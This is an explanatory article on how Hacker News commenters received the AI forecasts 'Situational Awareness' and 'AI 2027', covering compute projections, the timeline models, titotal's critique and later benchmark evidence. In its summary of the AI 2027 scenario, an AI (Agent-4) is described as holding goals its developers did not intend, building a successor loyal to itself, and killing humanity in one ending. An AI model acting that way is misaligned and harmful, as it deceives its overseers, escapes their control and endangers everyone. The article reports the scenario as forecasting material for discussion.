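# How Hacker News received two AI forecasts, Situational Awareness and AI 2027

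## The two forecasts and the Hacker News threads about them

Hacker News is a website where people post and discuss links, mostly about computing, science and start-up companies. Many of its users write software for a living, and in the 2020s they argued at length about how far and how fast artificial intelligence (AI) would develop. Two forecasts gave them specific predictions to argue about. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published "Situational Awareness", a set of essays arguing that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work about as well as people, could arrive by 2027. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, also formerly of OpenAI, and four co-authors published "AI 2027", a story with specific dates in which AI overtakes human researchers in 2027 and, in one of two endings, kills nearly everyone.

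### How Hacker News works

Y Combinator, a start-up investor, owns and funds Hacker News, which its co-founder Paul Graham launched in 2007. Anyone can read the site, but people must register a username to post. Most people in these discussions used pseudonyms. A submission is usually a title and a link, with a thread of comments and nested replies below it.

Each upvote adds roughly one point to a submission. According to Hacker News' *FAQ*, the ranking software divides a submission's points by a power of the time since someone posted it, and ranks comments the same way. If that power were 1.5, a four-hour-old story would need eight times the points of a one-hour-old story to rank equally. *How Hacker News ranking really works* (2013) explained that the software of that time recalculated most positions only occasionally, so a story could sit in the wrong place for many minutes. User flags,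 moderator decisions and a program that demotes "overheated" discussions also move stories down.

Hacker News users can upvote submissions but can't downvote them. Users with enough upvotes can downvote comments, which then fade on the page. The site asks people to vote for what they find intellectually interesting, so a submission's points measure interest, and a reader who thinks an article is wrong may still upvote it because they expect it to start a debate.

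The largest thread on either forecast was *AI 2027*, which Tenoke opened in April 2025. By their own accounts, its commenters included ahofmann, who developed "bog-standard PHP software"; lumenwrites, a web developer who used AI tools for hours every day; and amarcheschi, a university student who had just spent some time trying to get two chatbots to draw a plot. Much of the debate started from experience of this kind.

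### "Situational Awareness"

Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI much smarter than people. He had founded an investment firm focused on AGI by the time Axios summarised his essays in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). He released the 165-page series on 4 June 2024, as Kannegieter noted in *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024), a critical review.

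The forecast is in the first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*. Aschenbrenner called it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 models would do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. This was also his test for AGI, which he defined as a system that could fully automate his own job or his friends' jobs. He chose this demanding definition deliberately, complaining that other people were weakening the term until it meant a very good chatbot. His test didn't require robotics or adoption in medicine or law, which could come later.

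His method was to count orders of magnitude, or OOMs, of effective compute. One OOM is a factor of ten, and half an OOM is a factor of about 3.2. Effective compute is the computing power used in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, so a new algorithm that gets the same result from a tenth of the computing power raises it by one OOM.

The count combines two trends. Computing power for the largest training runs had grown by about 0.5 OOM a year for a decade and a half. The research group Epoch AI estimated that better algorithms had added roughly another 0.5 a year. Because the two gains multiply, their OOMs add, making one OOM, or a tenfold gain, each year. Over the four years from GPT-4's release in 2023 to the end of 2027, that comes to 4 OOMs, or 10,000-fold.

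Aschenbrenner's own best guess was higher, about 5 OOMs, or 100,000-fold. His estimates for the two periods were as follows.

| Source of gain | GPT-2 to GPT-4 (2019–2023) | Expected from 2023 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 3.5–4 OOMs | 2–3 OOMs |
| Algorithms | 1–2 OOMs | 1–3 OOMs, best guess 2 |
| Total effective compute | 4.5–6 OOMs | 3–6 OOMs, best guess 5 |

The difference between 4 and 5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) matters because Situational Awareness predicted a second jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which had taken at least 4.5. Continuing the yearly trends in computing power and algorithms falls short of that. Reaching 5 with the report's best guess for algorithms would take 3 OOMs of extra computing power, which meant a training cluster costing $100 billion or more. The report described 2 OOMs of extra computing power as very likely by the end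 of 2027, and 3 as only plausible.

Aschenbrenner then predicted the models' abilities by analogy rather than arithmetic. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary-school pupil and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler, and inferred that another jump of the same size would lead to models as capable as people with PhDs. He admitted that the comparison was highly imperfect. A reader could accept every figure in the table and still doubt that the extra OOMs would produce that improvement.

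On top of the count, he added gains from removing practical limits on a model, which he called "unhobbling". For example, a model does badly on a hard mathematics question if it has to answer at once, but much better if it can write out intermediate steps, even without a larger training run. He cited results from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, on tasks that require a model to act over many steps. The GPT-4 base model scored 5%. It scored 20% with the additional training it had at release, and nearly 40% by 2024 with better training, tools and surrounding software.

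The largest unhobbling Aschenbrenner had in mind was letting models think for longer. Models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. He assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, so the few hundred tokens a model could then use coherently amounted to a few minutes of work, and several million would amount to months. He took a ratio from an experiment on the board game Hex, in which about 1.2 OOMs more computing during play made up for 1 OOM less in training. If language models behaved similarly, 4 OOMs more thinking might be worth 3 OOMs more training, roughly the distance from GPT-3 to GPT-4. He acknowledged that this was a big "if". He expected that models that also had memory and could use a computer would become a "drop-in remote worker" that companies could assign projects lasting weeks.

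He acknowledged risks to the forecast that a slogan like "AGI by 2027" leaves out. AI companies were running out of internet text to train on, and he saw "a very real chance things stall out". He also did not think the pace could last, because spending on a single training cluster could not keep multiplying once it reached hundreds of billions of dollars. If this decade's growth did not produce AGI, the wait might be long. He did not give probabilities, as *Summary of Situational Awareness* observed, and without them it is hard to say what would prove him wrong.

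The later chapters of *Situational Awareness* follow from the first. Aschenbrenner predicted that hundreds of millions of AGI copies would take over AI research and compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. This intelligence explosion would end in superintelligence, AI far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work. He also expected trillions of dollars of investment in chips, data centres and power, a contest with China, and a US government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought controlling the resulting systems was an unsolved but solvable problem.

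### "AI 2027"

Kokotajlo wrote AI 2027 with the blogger Scott Alexander, the forecaster Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. Unlike Situational Awareness, AI 2027 narrates events in order instead of arguing for a date. Separate research supplements on topics such as computing power and security support the story.

*AI 2027* opens in mid-2025 with "stumbling agents", assistants that can order a burrito or add up a budget but aren't widely used. Out of public view, more specialised agents are starting to change coding and research. The story then follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that leads the American field, and its Chinese rival DeepCent. OpenBrain concentrates on automating its own research so that it can build the next AI sooner.

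In AI 2027, Agent-1 is good at many things and especially good at helping with AI research. Early in 2027, Chinese spies steal Agent-2. In March, OpenBrain develops a superhuman coder, an AI that does the coding work of AI research better, faster and more cheaply than the best human engineers, and runs many copies of it. Later that year, Agent-4 is better than people at AI research as a whole, and superintelligence follows within months. Randaly pointed out in *Comments on "AI 2027"* (2025) that the authors' median dates for the superhuman coder were 2028, 2030 or 2033, depending on the author, all later than the title year.

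The story splits into two endings in the autumn of 2027. OpenBrain's researchers find evidence that Agent-4 has goals other than the ones they tried to give it, the news leaks, and a committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using it. In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using it for fear of losing to China. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's aims, and in 2030 the AI kills humanity with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee shuts Agent-4 down, and OpenBrain rebuilds from models whose reasoning people can read. It still reaches superintelligence, which a small group controls.

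On Hacker News, mchusma remarked that even the "slowdown" ending has, by 2030, a robot economy, a cure for ageing, brain uploading and work on a Dyson sphere, a structure for collecting the energy of a star. Another user, zurfer, thought it implausible that one firm, OpenBrain, would steadily pull ahead, arguing that in the two years before April 2025 the leading companies' models had become more alike and different companies had repeatedly taken the lead. The same user doubted that a company would use most of its computing power for research while customers were asking for more, since a rival could serve those customers and put the revenue into its own research. Zurfer's two points are compatible with rapid progress, but they bear on whether a single company's decision in one month could settle so much.

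As of December 2026, the decisive months in the AI 2027 scenario are still ahead. Situational Awareness and AI 2027 differ in form, but both predict that AI will become good enough to do AI research and that progress will then speed up sharply. Many of the arguments that commenters made against one therefore apply to the other.

### The threads

Most of the traceable discussion concerns "AI 2027". The main threads, in order, are these:

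- "AI 2027", 3 April 2025. This is Tenoke's submission of the scenario on the day it came out, with 949 points and 621 comments in a later count.
- "The 'AI 2027' Scenario: How realistic is it?", May 2025, 129 points. The link led to an essay by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims made for deep learning.
- "A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models", June 2025, 90 points. Here the subject was a long technical attack by the pseudonymous writer titotal on the model behind the scenario's dates.
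- "Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts", June 2025. The user jsnider3 submitted this analysis by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, of titotal's critique. It had 36 points after six hours and remained a small thread.
- *Leopold Aschenbrenner: Situational Awareness Two Years On*, May 2026. The submission appears to link to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a retrospective that found his forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on politics.

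A search found no Hacker News threads from June 2024 about Aschenbrenner's essays, so the site's first reaction to them is unclear. The discussion that can be traced mostly shows how Hacker News received AI 2027.

Titotal's critique, the most detailed examination of the scenario's dates, received less than a tenth as many points as AI 2027. Luck and the time of posting affect any single score, but a gap that wide suggests that far more users noticed the scenario than the technical case against its dates.

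### What comments can show

These threads are a poor measure of what programmers in general think. The 621 comments came from fewer than 621 people. In one branch of the April 2025 thread, kubb wrote five comments and lumenwrites wrote four. People with no strong reaction to an article seldom comment. The site hides a comment's points from other readers, so they cannot tell whether a forcefully argued view is also popular. Nobody can check whether a pseudonymous commenter has the job he describes.

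Predictions on Hacker News are also awkward to follow up, because the site closes threads to new comments after two weeks. Ahofmann called the whole scenario "horse manure", forecast that AGI would not happen, and ended with "See you in two years", but nobody can settle the matter in that thread. Users who want to return to an old forecast have to link to it from a newer thread, as abecedarius did in April 2025 with a prediction he had made three and a half years earlier.

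Threads are good evidence of which arguments people made and how others answered them. Tenoke asked ahofmann why progress should stop so close to its present level. PollardsRho answered that recent gains had come from using far more computing power, and that each further improvement required more than the last. AnimalMuppet objected to the question because ahofmann had expected AI to keep improving and had denied only that this would lead to AGI. Between them, the four commenters separated two easily confused claims, that progress will slow down and that this kind of progress will not lead to general intelligence.

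## Objections that AI progress would slow, and what happened

The only traceable Hacker News submission about Aschenbrenner's essays, *Leopold Aschenbrenner: Situational Awareness Two Years On*, received one point and no replies. But commenters on AI 2027 argued about the trends he relied on, and checks published elsewhere show how those trends have held up.

Situational Awareness based its projections on a pace of about half an order of magnitude a year, which later evidence roughly supports. The retrospective linked in the May 2026 submission listed eight of the essay's technology and infrastructure predictions as confirmed and eight of its political and economic predictions as wrong. Most of the confirmed predictions concern test scores or the inputs to AI. They include gains from letting models think for longer, top scores on GPQA (a test of PhD-level science questions), and electricity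 becoming the main constraint. Commenters mainly disputed whether the inputs could keep growing, and whether more of them would produce a machine that can do a researcher's job.

### Diminishing returns

In Tenoke's April 2025 thread, PollardsRho argued from the premise that a model's quality rises with the logarithm of its resources. If each tenfold increase in resources brings one step of improvement, three steps take 1,000 times the resources and six steps take a million times. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, did better than earlier models but used more computing power. GPT-4.5 seemed to PollardsRho a small advance on GPT-4 for a lot of money. PollardsRho compared models to cars, which have become much more efficient over 50 years but are still limited by drag, and which nobody expects to run without fuel.

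Aschenbrenner's count of orders of magnitude assumes much the same logarithmic relation. If resources grow tenfold every year, logarithmic returns still produce steady progress, so PollardsRho's law implies a slowdown only once resources stop multiplying. Lumenwrites granted that rising costs might slow progress somewhat, but found it hard to believe that better algorithms, better hardware and new investment would all stop.

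The best measurements since then favour lumenwrites. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reported that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes in 50% of attempts. It was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. At face value, that is nearly five doublings in 20 months, though the change of tasks makes the two figures hard to compare exactly.

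PollardsRho suggested that AI in 2027 might compare to AI in 2025 as a new Lexus does to an old Kia, nicer but not ten times faster. For software tasks, that estimate now looks much too low. Longer time horizons don't show that each gain has become cheaper, though, so they don't refute the claim about cost.

Other commenters expected an S-curve. In the thread on titotal's critique, stephc_int13 wrote that almost every curve that looks exponential is really logistic (S-shaped). A logistic curve's percentage growth rate falls linearly as the level rises towards the ceiling, so at a tenth of the ceiling it is still 90% of its initial value. Early data therefore look almost the same whether the ceiling is near, far away or absent, so even if a curve must eventually flatten, it is hard to predict when from early data.

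mlsu made the objection as a joke. A niece who weighed 3 kg a year earlier now weighed 8.9 kg, so in about 50 years she would outweigh the moon. (The sum is right: nearly tripling every year would take her there in about 46 years.) Workaccount2 replied that people know how babies grow because they have watched many of them. AI was more like an alien blob that had gone from 3 kg to 9 kg in a year and kept eating, and nobody had seen a blob's growth curve before. _Algernon_ answered that people have seen plenty of other things grow, so a sensible model should include diminishing returns anyway.

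The blob comparison better fits what people know, but it is an argument from ignorance. It removes the reason to expect AI to stop at a particular size without giving a reason to expect it to continue. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, accepted that no process grows forever but objected to people treating this as evidence of where growth will stop. Random Chaos' summary of the post lists some of his examples of forecasters predicting a slowdown too early. Official forecasts of solar power kept falling short of what people installed, and a Wharton paper fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons just before the next model came out.

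tsurba, a machine-learning researcher, offered an S-curve that events could test. Tsurba argued in April 2025 that five inputs were all at or near the end of their steep growth: internet text, training data that people write on purpose, model size, easy algorithmic inventions, and the computing power that companies could buy or build. Tsurba proposed checking back in two years. There are four months left, and METR's results are hard to square with the idea that progress was about to flatten. Tsurba also predicted that scaling up language models wouldn't work for physical jobs such as cleaning, which METR's software tasks don't test.

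### Electricity, chips and money

Siliconc0w thought electricity would be the limit because companies couldn't build enough power supply by 2027, a problem AI 2027 didn't seem to address. Aurornis complained that AI 2027 had drawn an exponential curve and then imagined events to fit it, ignoring how hard it is to manufacture chips and connect them into larger training networks.

The authors had in fact written a supplement on computing power, and joshjob42 went through it. It assumed that spending would grow about tenfold in two and a half years, and that by late 2027 OpenBrain would use 10,000 very large chips to run its models. Together these would equal about a million H100s, the Nvidia chip that serves as a common unit. Joshjob42 then estimated how many AI workers the hardware could run:

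- The supplement's human-level model has 10 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Producing one token takes roughly two operations per parameter.
- At ten words a second, or about 13 tokens, that comes to some 270 trillion operations a second. Joshjob42 rounded this to 300 trillion and counted it as a tenth of an H100.
- A million H100s could then run about ten million copies. An H100's usual rating is nearer 1,000 trillion operations a second, which would cut the number to about three million.

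Ten words a second is also about eight times the thinking speed that Aschenbrenner assumed for people, so on his figures each copy would do the work of several people. Even if the hardware estimate were off by a good deal, the workforce would still be enormous. Joshjob42 thought the weak point was instead the assumption that a model of that size would be as capable as a person. In Joshjob42's view, matching a Nobel-winning scientist might take 10 to 100 times more computing power than the authors expected, or even 1,000 times.

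Both siliconc0w and Aschenbrenner expected electricity to become the bottleneck, and the May 2026 retrospective judged Aschenbrenner's prediction correct. They disagreed about whether this would happen soon enough to stop rapid progress by 2027. Power limits had not stopped it by November 2026, when METR reported its 27-hour time horizons. It is still unclear whether companies can power the computing that AI 2027 forecasts for late 2027.

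KaiserPro expected AI's effect on the economy to slow its progress. Once AI seriously affected work, it would cause mass unemployment, people without wages would stop spending and borrowing, and banks would no longer have the profits to fund more AI. KaiserPro was concerned about modest gains as well as total automation, and said a 10% rise in productivity across Britain's service sector might remove 8% of all the country's jobs. No_wizard replied that firms would eventually use AI to make workers more productive and would hire more of them. Alecco thought companies run by AI could trade with one another.

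The feedback KaiserPro describes begins only after AI has displaced a great many workers, whereas OpenBrain first uses AI for its own research. The feedback could therefore cut off investment before superintelligence only if mass unemployment came early.

Financial trouble did arrive, but for a different reason. The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not* reported in August 2026 that huge spending and rising financing costs had made investors question the returns on AI. AI stocks fell, banks demanded more collateral, and Aschenbrenner's fund, which had borrowed heavily, had to make emergency sales. Construction of data centres and power supply continued.

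Revenue has also lagged behind his forecast. *How did Leopold do*, a March 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, used the AI model Claude to grade his predictions and rated AI revenue the clearest miss. He had predicted $100 billion, and the actual figure was at most $60 billion. Readers there disputed some of the grades, and one who kept a separate scorecard had picked the prediction that open-source AI would fade as the worst miss. Money remains the most serious of these objections because a revenue shortfall makes the next tenfold increase in spending harder to finance, though it doesn't show that the technology has stalled.

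### Training data

In the May 2025 thread on Gary Marcus's essay, api asked where AI would get the data to go beyond human level. Api argued that human intelligence came from evolution and from acting in the world. A "brain in a vat" could rearrange what it knew but couldn't discover anything new, so an AI that improved itself by reasoning alone would be like a perpetual-motion machine. Api accepted, though, that an AI with only human intelligence might be superhuman in many ways if it worked without rest.

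Tux3 gave Go as a counterexample. Programs have become better at it than any person by playing against themselves, without any contact with the physical world. Code and mathematics could work similarly, because it is easier to invent new problems than to solve them. AI companies might run out of text, but they wouldn't run out of problems until their models were far beyond human level.

Several replies pointed out that Go has fixed rules and a clear winner. mrandish argued that outside fields such as pure mathematics and logic, a mind can't tell whether its new ideas are right without testing them against what they describe. Siliconc0w had made a related point about law, where grading an answer takes slow, expensive human work.

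Tsurba added a point about GRPO, a training method used by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. In GRPO, a model attempts the same problem several times and learns from the attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, the scores don't differ and the model learns nothing. The method therefore needs scored problems that get gradually harder, and tsurba doubted that such problem sets existed for most interesting work.

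By this point both sides accepted that AI could learn beyond its human examples where something reliably checks the answers, but they disagreed about how much valuable work is like that. The most important case for these forecasts is AI research, much of which can happen inside a data centre. A model can propose a change, run the experiment and measure the result, which counts as contact with the world in api's sense and doesn't require a robot.

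Recent results suggest that models are getting good at it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model drew the conclusions. Compared with the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts, the model was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing power, and that efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. METR also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score. Api's objection is now much weaker for software and AI research, but these experiments don't cover fields where each test takes months in a laboratory.

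A narrower objection, that models learn much less than people do from small amounts of data, has held up better. Vegenoid raised it and called AGI within two years "extremely unlikely". Another user replied with research from Anthropic in which its model Claude, writing a poem, chose a rhyme several words ahead. This was evidence that Claude doesn't only react to the last word, but it didn't address how much data Claude had needed. Even ben_w, who disputed mlsu's claim that the data had run out, called AI "stupid" for needing far more data than animals do.

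### Experience with generated code

Many commenters judged the forecasts by how AI affected their own work. One of them, ahofmann, had been frightened by GPT-4 because there was so much PHP code for a model to learn from. By April 2025 ahofmann was no longer afraid, because fixing AI's code often took longer than writing the code by hand. A colleague had submitted 50 lines of generated code, including a timer, for something that needed a single page element with two style settings. Ahofmann thought models would have to become hundreds or even thousands of times faster, and handle much more text at once, before they could work out how a feature should fit into an existing program. Ahofmann thought that might be feasible in five or eight years, "but not two".

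Kody similarly complained that AI could barely produce a first version of a product and almost never made a useful change to it afterwards, and that senior engineers were approving bad generated code that kody then had to fix. Lumenwrites estimated that AI could do 60–80% of the work that had needed a person two years earlier. It still made mistakes and couldn't finish jobs alone, but lumenwrites saw no sign of progress slowing.

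These accounts are mostly compatible, because ahofmann and kody described how good the tools were, while lumenwrites described how fast they were changing. Bad code in April 2025 was weak evidence about 2027 unless the tools had also stopped improving. Kody did argue that they had, calling Claude only marginally more impressive than ChatGPT had been "a few years ago". Senordevnyc replied that this meant comparing Claude with GPT-3.5, and found the difference much larger.

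Echelon raised a better technical doubt in the thread on titotal's critique, asking whether small errors would multiply over a long job. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't correct itself has a 37% chance of finishing 100 steps without a mistake. At 99.9%, the chance is 90%. Compounding errors make long jobs hard, but by the same arithmetic, a small gain in reliability can greatly lengthen the jobs a model can do.

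*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026), published fifteen months after ahofmann's comment, described moving Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from one programming language to another. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and one engineer supervising Claude finished the work in 11 days. That is far beyond what the tools ahofmann and kody described could do. But a rewrite is a favourable case, because the existing program shows what the new one should do. It therefore hardly tests ahofmann's complaint that AI didn't understand what people wanted. An expert was also in charge, which fits burningion's argument in 2025 that good results depended on skilled programmers steering the models. METR's measure should be read with similar caution, because a model with a 27-hour score on it fails half the time on tasks of that length, so somebody has to check its work for failures.

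### The predictions with dates

Ahofmann wrote "See you in two years", which means April 2027. Whether AGI has arrived by then will depend on whose definition people use. Ahofmann also predicted that language models would remain tools that got "slightly, or quite a bit better", which is vague enough to fit almost any improvement short of AGI.

When mitthrowaway2 asked for intellectual tasks that AI wouldn't be able to do by 2027, kubb listed writing a compelling novel, building a software system that solves a real problem, operating heavy machinery, making 3D models or a sprite sheet (the set of matching images that animates a game character), designing a building, and teaching. Other users disputed several of these. Lumenwrites said they were already learning from AI every day, and cheevly said people had been generating sprite sheets since 2023. Pixl97 said they had watched one person supervise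 a group of bulldozers as they cut down a hill.

Kubb then made two of the tests stricter. AI would have to replace a teacher or an artist, and the machine would have to be an excavator building a stretch of road. The software item now looks wrong, given METR's results. The verdict on teaching and art depends on whether AI has to do the task or replace the person, and nobody in the thread said how to judge whether a novel is compelling.

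Zurfer's doubt that one company would steadily pull ahead has held up so far. *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* (Epoch AI, November 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174 on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks, against 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the lead equalled roughly four months of progress. Six days later, Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* found OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with Fable 5.2. However, the index covers public models, and OpenBrain's advantage in *AI 2027* comes largely from models it does not release.

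An older forecast suggests that Hacker News users tended to underestimate AI progress. In 2021, a user named Abecedarius predicted what AI would be able to do in five years, and in April 2025 judged that AI had passed that level around the start of the year. Almost everyone else in the 2021 thread had expected less. Abecedarius was assessing their own prediction, but the others' lower expectations can be read in the thread.

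The longest-running prediction is about the economy. Airocker joked about betting 10 million against the AI 2027 scenario, since nobody could collect if it came true. To avoid that problem, jmccambridge bet on economic growth, which should surge before any catastrophe. The bet was that US growth, after inflation, would not exceed 10% in any year from 2025 to 2030, a threshold a few points above the highest rate of the previous 60 years. jmccambridge reasoned that if AI were transforming the world by late 2027, the economy should show it during the preceding year.

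Growth in 2025 was roughly 2%, so the bet started well for jmccambridge. The outcome depends on how quickly AI spreads through the economy, which may lag well behind what the best models can do. If AI companies use their strongest systems mainly for their own research, as OpenBrain does in AI 2027, jmccambridge could win every year until the forecasters are proved right about the technology.

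## How AI 2027 arrived at its dates, and objections to the method

AI 2027's dates depend on when a company first develops a superhuman coder, which happens in March 2027 in the story. *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic's (2025) supplement to the story, estimates when this could happen and includes separate estimates from professional forecasters at FutureSearch.

AI 2027's definition of a superhuman coder is demanding. An AI company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies of the AI as it has human research engineers, and each copy must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A company with 100 engineers would have 3,000 copies, which together would do as much coding as 90,000 of its best engineer. The definition covers building experiments but not deciding which ones to run.

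### Extending the time-horizon trend

The simpler of two models extends METR's time-horizon measurements. Lifland and Jurkovic used the length of task an AI completes 80% of the time, which is shorter than the 50% horizon METR usually reports. They started from 15 minutes, the figure for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in March 2025.

METR had found that horizons doubled about every 7 months from 2019 to 2025, but every 3.5 months from 2024 onwards. Lifland and Jurkovic settled on a doubling time of 4.5 months, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9. They also thought doublings might get faster, which would make a large difference over several years.

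Suppose a model has a horizon of one hour, and this doubles every seven months. Reaching 128 hours takes seven doublings, or 49 months. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the last, the doublings take 7 months, 6.3 months, 5.7 months and so on, and the horizon reaches 128 hours in about 37 months. Infinitely many of these doublings would take only 70 months (7 divided by 0.1), so the curve reaches infinity at that point, whatever the starting horizon.

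Lifland gave this superexponential growth a 45% chance, steady doubling 45% and slowing growth 10%. Jurkovic's figures were 40%, 50% and 10%. They disagreed much more about the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic's central guess was six weeks of work. Lifland's was ten years, because he thought METR's tasks and human comparisons made AI look better than it would on real projects. A work year here is 2,000 hours, so their central values imply these waiting times from March 2025, before any other adjustment:

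| Horizon needed | Doublings from 15 minutes | Steady doubling | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic: 250 hours | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| Lifland: 20,000 hours | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |

The thresholds differ by a factor of 80, but on the accelerating curve that costs only about eight months.

Lifland and Jurkovic then added about four months for the AI to become cheap and fast enough and subtracted about one because companies have better models than the ones they have released. They ran the calculation thousands of times, each time drawing the uncertain numbers from ranges.

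They also assumed that AI would speed up AI research. Progress in algorithms would start at about 1.1 times its normal speed and rise to 8.5 times on Lifland's central estimate, or 5.5 on Jurkovic's, by the time a superhuman coder arrived. They counted growth in computing power as the other half of AI progress and assumed it would not speed up, so at 8.5 times, overall progress would run at 4.75 times its normal speed. Lifland's median from this model was August 2027, which is earlier than either of his waiting times in the table implies. The research speed-up is a large part of the reason.

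### Starting from a benchmark

Lifland put more weight on a second model, which starts from RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research engineering tasks. The best AI score at the time was about 0.6. Lifland and Jurkovic counted the benchmark as mastered once an AI scored 1.5, roughly what they expected the best human to score with eight hours per task. An S-curve fitted to past scores, with an assumed ceiling of 2.0, reached 1.5 in 2026.

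An AI that can do RE-Bench still can't do an engineer's job, so the forecasters listed what it would lack and guessed how long each gap would take to close. Their central estimates, in months of progress at the 2024 pace, were:

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals, without ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
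| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The columns add up to about 43, 33 and 75 months, but the simulation's medians differ because the ranges are lopsided. Lifland's range for vague goals, for example, ran from 0.8 to 45 months. The research speed-up then shortens the total time.

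Randaly objected that people are bad at listing such gaps and keep discovering new ones after AI has closed the old ones. An author replied that earlier benchmarks had been more obviously far from what a superhuman coder would need. The model accounts for this problem only in its "anything else" row, for which FutureSearch allowed nearly three times as long as Lifland did.

This model gave medians of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. After adjusting for factors outside both models, the forecasters arrived at 2030, 2028 and 2033. FutureSearch said in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* that it added about a year mainly because governments might intervene and companies might stumble or not prioritize superhuman coders. Lifland's 80% range ran from 2026 to beyond 2050. People using the same model got answers five years apart, so the dates depend heavily on the forecasters'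 guesses.

### titotal's critique and the authors' reply

titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, went through the method and its code. titotal, a computational physicist, objected most strongly to the superexponential curve. With a first doubling of 4.5 months and a 10% reduction each time, it reaches infinity after 45 months, around the end of 2028.

The starting horizon therefore hardly affects the arrival date on that curve. A Reddit user had changed it from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, though the median moved to 2035 because many of the simulated runs used slower curves. On the accelerating curve with Lifland's ten-year threshold, cutting the starting horizon by that factor of 60 billion adds only eight months. Lifland replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon that far should also lower the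 chance of superexponential growth, because the case for it is stronger at long horizons. That reply addresses the nanosecond test, but it doesn't justify the 10% figure, which the original model treated as certain.

AI 2027 defended the curve mainly by arguing that a person who can do week-long tasks needs few new skills to do year-long ones. titotal doubted this, especially for AI, because there are far more examples and tutorials for short tasks than for long ones. In a follow-up comment, titotal pointed out that on the central values AI would go from tasks of 1,000 work-years to tasks of 10,000 in about five weeks, and asked what could change so much in that time. Even at Lifland's threshold of ten work-years, the horizon would double about every 25 days. Jurkovic's lower threshold avoids the most extreme part of the curve.

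titotal also found that the authors' central curves matched METR's past data poorly. Two other curves, each with three adjustable numbers, fitted the 11 data points better and about equally well. One reached infinity by 2030, and the other gave a horizon of a few months. Events since then have favoured the authors on the pace, though not on the shape. METR's later results amount to nearly five doublings in the 20 months to November 2026. Before any research speed-up, the authors' steady curve implies 4.4 doublings in that time and their accelerating curve 5.6, while METR's old seven-month trend implies 2.9. The fast growth of 2024 was not a blip, as titotal had warned it might be, but the data still can't tell the two curves apart.

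titotal tested the formula for the research speed-up by running it backwards, and found that it made AI progress in 2025 about 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic work by 3–30%. In December 2025 the forecasters disclosed a bug in the code for this formula. They had meant only the gain above normal speed to grow exponentially, but the code applied the growth to the whole multiplier. In their example, research halfway to a superhuman coder ran at 3.06 times normal speed instead of 1.87. The bug made the model's median about nine months too early. The intended formula never falls below normal speed when run backwards, so it would have passed titotal's test.

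The RE-Bench curve did not feed into the simulation. Each forecaster had instead chosen a range of dates by judgement. titotal fitted the scores without assuming a ceiling, and the result suggested that AI had already almost stopped improving. Lifland replied that a ceiling of 0.5 made no sense when reference solutions scored 1.0. He was right, but this means his own ceiling came from judgement and not from the trend. He accepted that RE-Bench might not belong in the model.

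Finally, the graph the authors had shown the public did not come from their model. Its caption gave a 15% reduction per doubling where the model used 10%, its last point was 30 minutes instead of 15, and it left out GPT-2 and GPT-3. Scott Alexander had described a version of it as AI 2027's prediction. Lifland compared it with simulated runs, agreed it wasn't representative, and apologised.

Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, paid titotal a $500 bounty for the corrections and removed an argument about release delays that titotal had shown to support the opposite conclusion. But he defended using intuition where data were lacking, and called the model the "least bad" one available. His updated version still gave a 25–40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. Mowshowitz thought titotal had demanded too close a match with past data in several places. That is a fair defence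 of forecasting by judgement, but the website's graphs and code had made it hard to see that the forecast relied on judgement. AI 2027 added a disclaimer about this in December 2025.

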